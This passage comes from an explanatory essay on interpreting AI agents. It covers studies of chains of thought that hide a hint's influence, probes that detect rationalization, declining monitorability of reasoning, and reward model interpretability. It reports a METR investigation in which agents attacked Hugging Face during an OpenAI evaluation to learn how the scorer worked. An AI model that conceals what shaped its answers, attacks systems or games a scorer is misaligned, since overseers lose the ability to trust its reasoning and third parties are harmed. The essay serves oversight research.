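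What a customer learns also depends on whether she can see the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their final answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for exactly one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the hint there.

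An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to closely related questions, and reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help. "The tank is low" would help someone predict what the dispatcher will do with another taxi that is low on fuel, but not what the dispatcher would have done without the message about the depot manager. The test's result therefore depends on which related questions the researchers choose.

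How much written reasoning reveals can also change between models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, meaning that overseers are less able to detect problems by reading it.

### Reading the influence from activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a hint's influence inside the network. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with three small open-weight models, using questions from four multiple-choice collections. They suggested each possible answer in turn and compared the model's choice with the one it made without a hint. They labelled a case "motivated" if the model switched to the suggested answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that answer anyway.

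These cases can look the same to a reader, because the model gives the suggested answer in both and may offer similar reasons. The researchers therefore left out chains of thought that openly mentioned the hint and trained probes to tell motivated from aligned cases. These probes were more flexible than the linear probes used on the Sokoban agent. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small language model, the full prompt, reasoning and answer.

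A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano received only a description of the hint. A stronger language model might also have done better.

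In a harder test, the early probe had to distinguish motivated cases from all others, including those in which the model would resist the hint. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random motivated case higher than a random case of another kind, ranged from 65% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too unreliable to determine why a model gave a particular answer.

Other probes, trained to recover which answer the hint had suggested, were right more than 86% of the time at the end of the reasoning for two of the models, even though the text did not mention the hint. The probes were also accurate when the model had rejected the hint, so the activations can contain a hint that did not determine the answer, just as a chess network's activations can contain a plan that the network does not follow.

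Mirtaheri and Belkin do not know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the answer. An engineer who suspects a particular hint can remove it and rerun the model without access to its weights. A probe would be more useful if it could detect influences nobody thought to remove, but Mirtaheri and Belkin have so far tested theirs only on multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

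### An environment that nobody can write down

The taxi's transition function can be written as a short list of rules, but the dispatcher's would have to include the booking database, the map service, the traffic and every program its tools can reach, some of which other people may change at any time. Nobody has a complete list of preconditions for the dispatcher, so a search through altered environments cannot start from one.

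Developers sometimes replace the real tools with a simulation. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters simulates the environment. An explainer could rerun such a simulation with one detail changed, such as a fuel level, but could not read its rules directly, because they are spread across the simulating model's parameters.

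*EnvACE* (2026) trains the agent to produce the tools' responses itself, so that it can rehearse several actions before carrying out the most promising one. If the dispatcher rehearsed driving west and wrote that the taxi had run out of fuel, the onlooker would learn what the dispatcher expected to happen. Such a rehearsal resembles a belief map in words. It could still be wrong about how the real tools respond, and someone would have to check whether changing the predicted response changes the dispatcher's choice.

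Some rules are easier to change for a language model than for the taxi agent. If the dispatcher's instructions say that every move uses fuel, an engineer can delete that sentence and run the same model again without retraining. If the taxi then goes straight to the passenger, the sentence affected its route. If it still goes to the station, the engineer learns less, because the model's training text also covered fuel.

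How a task is scored can also explain behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR found that agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

### When the reward is a network too

People can read a program that checks whether the passenger arrived to see what earned a reward. But if the company uses a reward model trained on passengers' preferences, it has a second network to explain. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls their interpretability an open challenge and notes that people typically treat them as black boxes.

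*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian and Kirk, 2025) examined ten open-source reward models by computing their scores for every possible one-token response to prompts that involve values. A vocabulary is small enough to search in full, so the researchers did not have to guess which responses would be revealing.

One study found large differences between reward models trained for similar purposes. The reward models' scores also changed with the wording of the prompt, in ways that resemble human biases, and they overvalued common tokens. So "the language model writes this way because people prefer it" may be a poor explanation, even if the reward model learned from people's preferences. A dispatcher trained with such a reward model might write bland messages to passengers because common words score well, whether or not passengers like them.

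The search becomes impractical for longer responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible two-token responses. Real answers are usually much longer than one token, and a reward model may score a word on its own differently from the same word in a full sentence. The findings show that these reward models have biases, but not how strongly the biases affect the training of a language model.

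Other researchers look inside the reward model. According to *reward-lens* (2026), most existing tools assume that a network ends by choosing a token, while a reward model ends with a single number. The library therefore uses the weights $w_r$ that turn the final activation $h$ into the score. If $h$ is a sum of contributions $h_i$ from different parts of the network, then, apart from any constant,

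$$r = w_r^{\top} h = \sum_i w_r^{\top} h_i$$

This divides the score between parts of the network, much as reward decomposition divides a Q-value between parts of the reward. But the parts of the network have no names, so if the taxi company found that one of them contributed a lot, it would not learn from this what its reward model scores highly.

Some reward models are built with interpretable parts. *Sailing by the Stars* describes one with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but notes that its explanations are limited to these dimensions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that does not need separate human ratings because it calculates its score from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The model reportedly performs better than conventional reward models, and people can change the weight of each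 feature. Its explanations still depend on correct labels for those features, and Ma and colleagues' results show that such labels can easily be wrong.

Fully understanding a reward model reveals only what training rewarded. The language model may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

### Who has access

The evidence from Young, Mirtaheri and Belkin, and Christian and Kirk comes from models that anyone can download. It may not apply to models that companies keep private, and outsiders cannot repeat the activation tests on them. Developers who publish a model's weights also do not necessarily publish its training environment or reward model. Young describes the two OLMo models he tested as fully open, with public data, code and weights. Outsiders with enough computing power could in principle retrain such a model with a changed reward.

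Access to private models depends on the company. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far more than an ordinary customer would see. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so readers can check only a small part of the evidence.

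The transcripts can show what the agents were trying to do during the evaluation, but they may not show how training produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.
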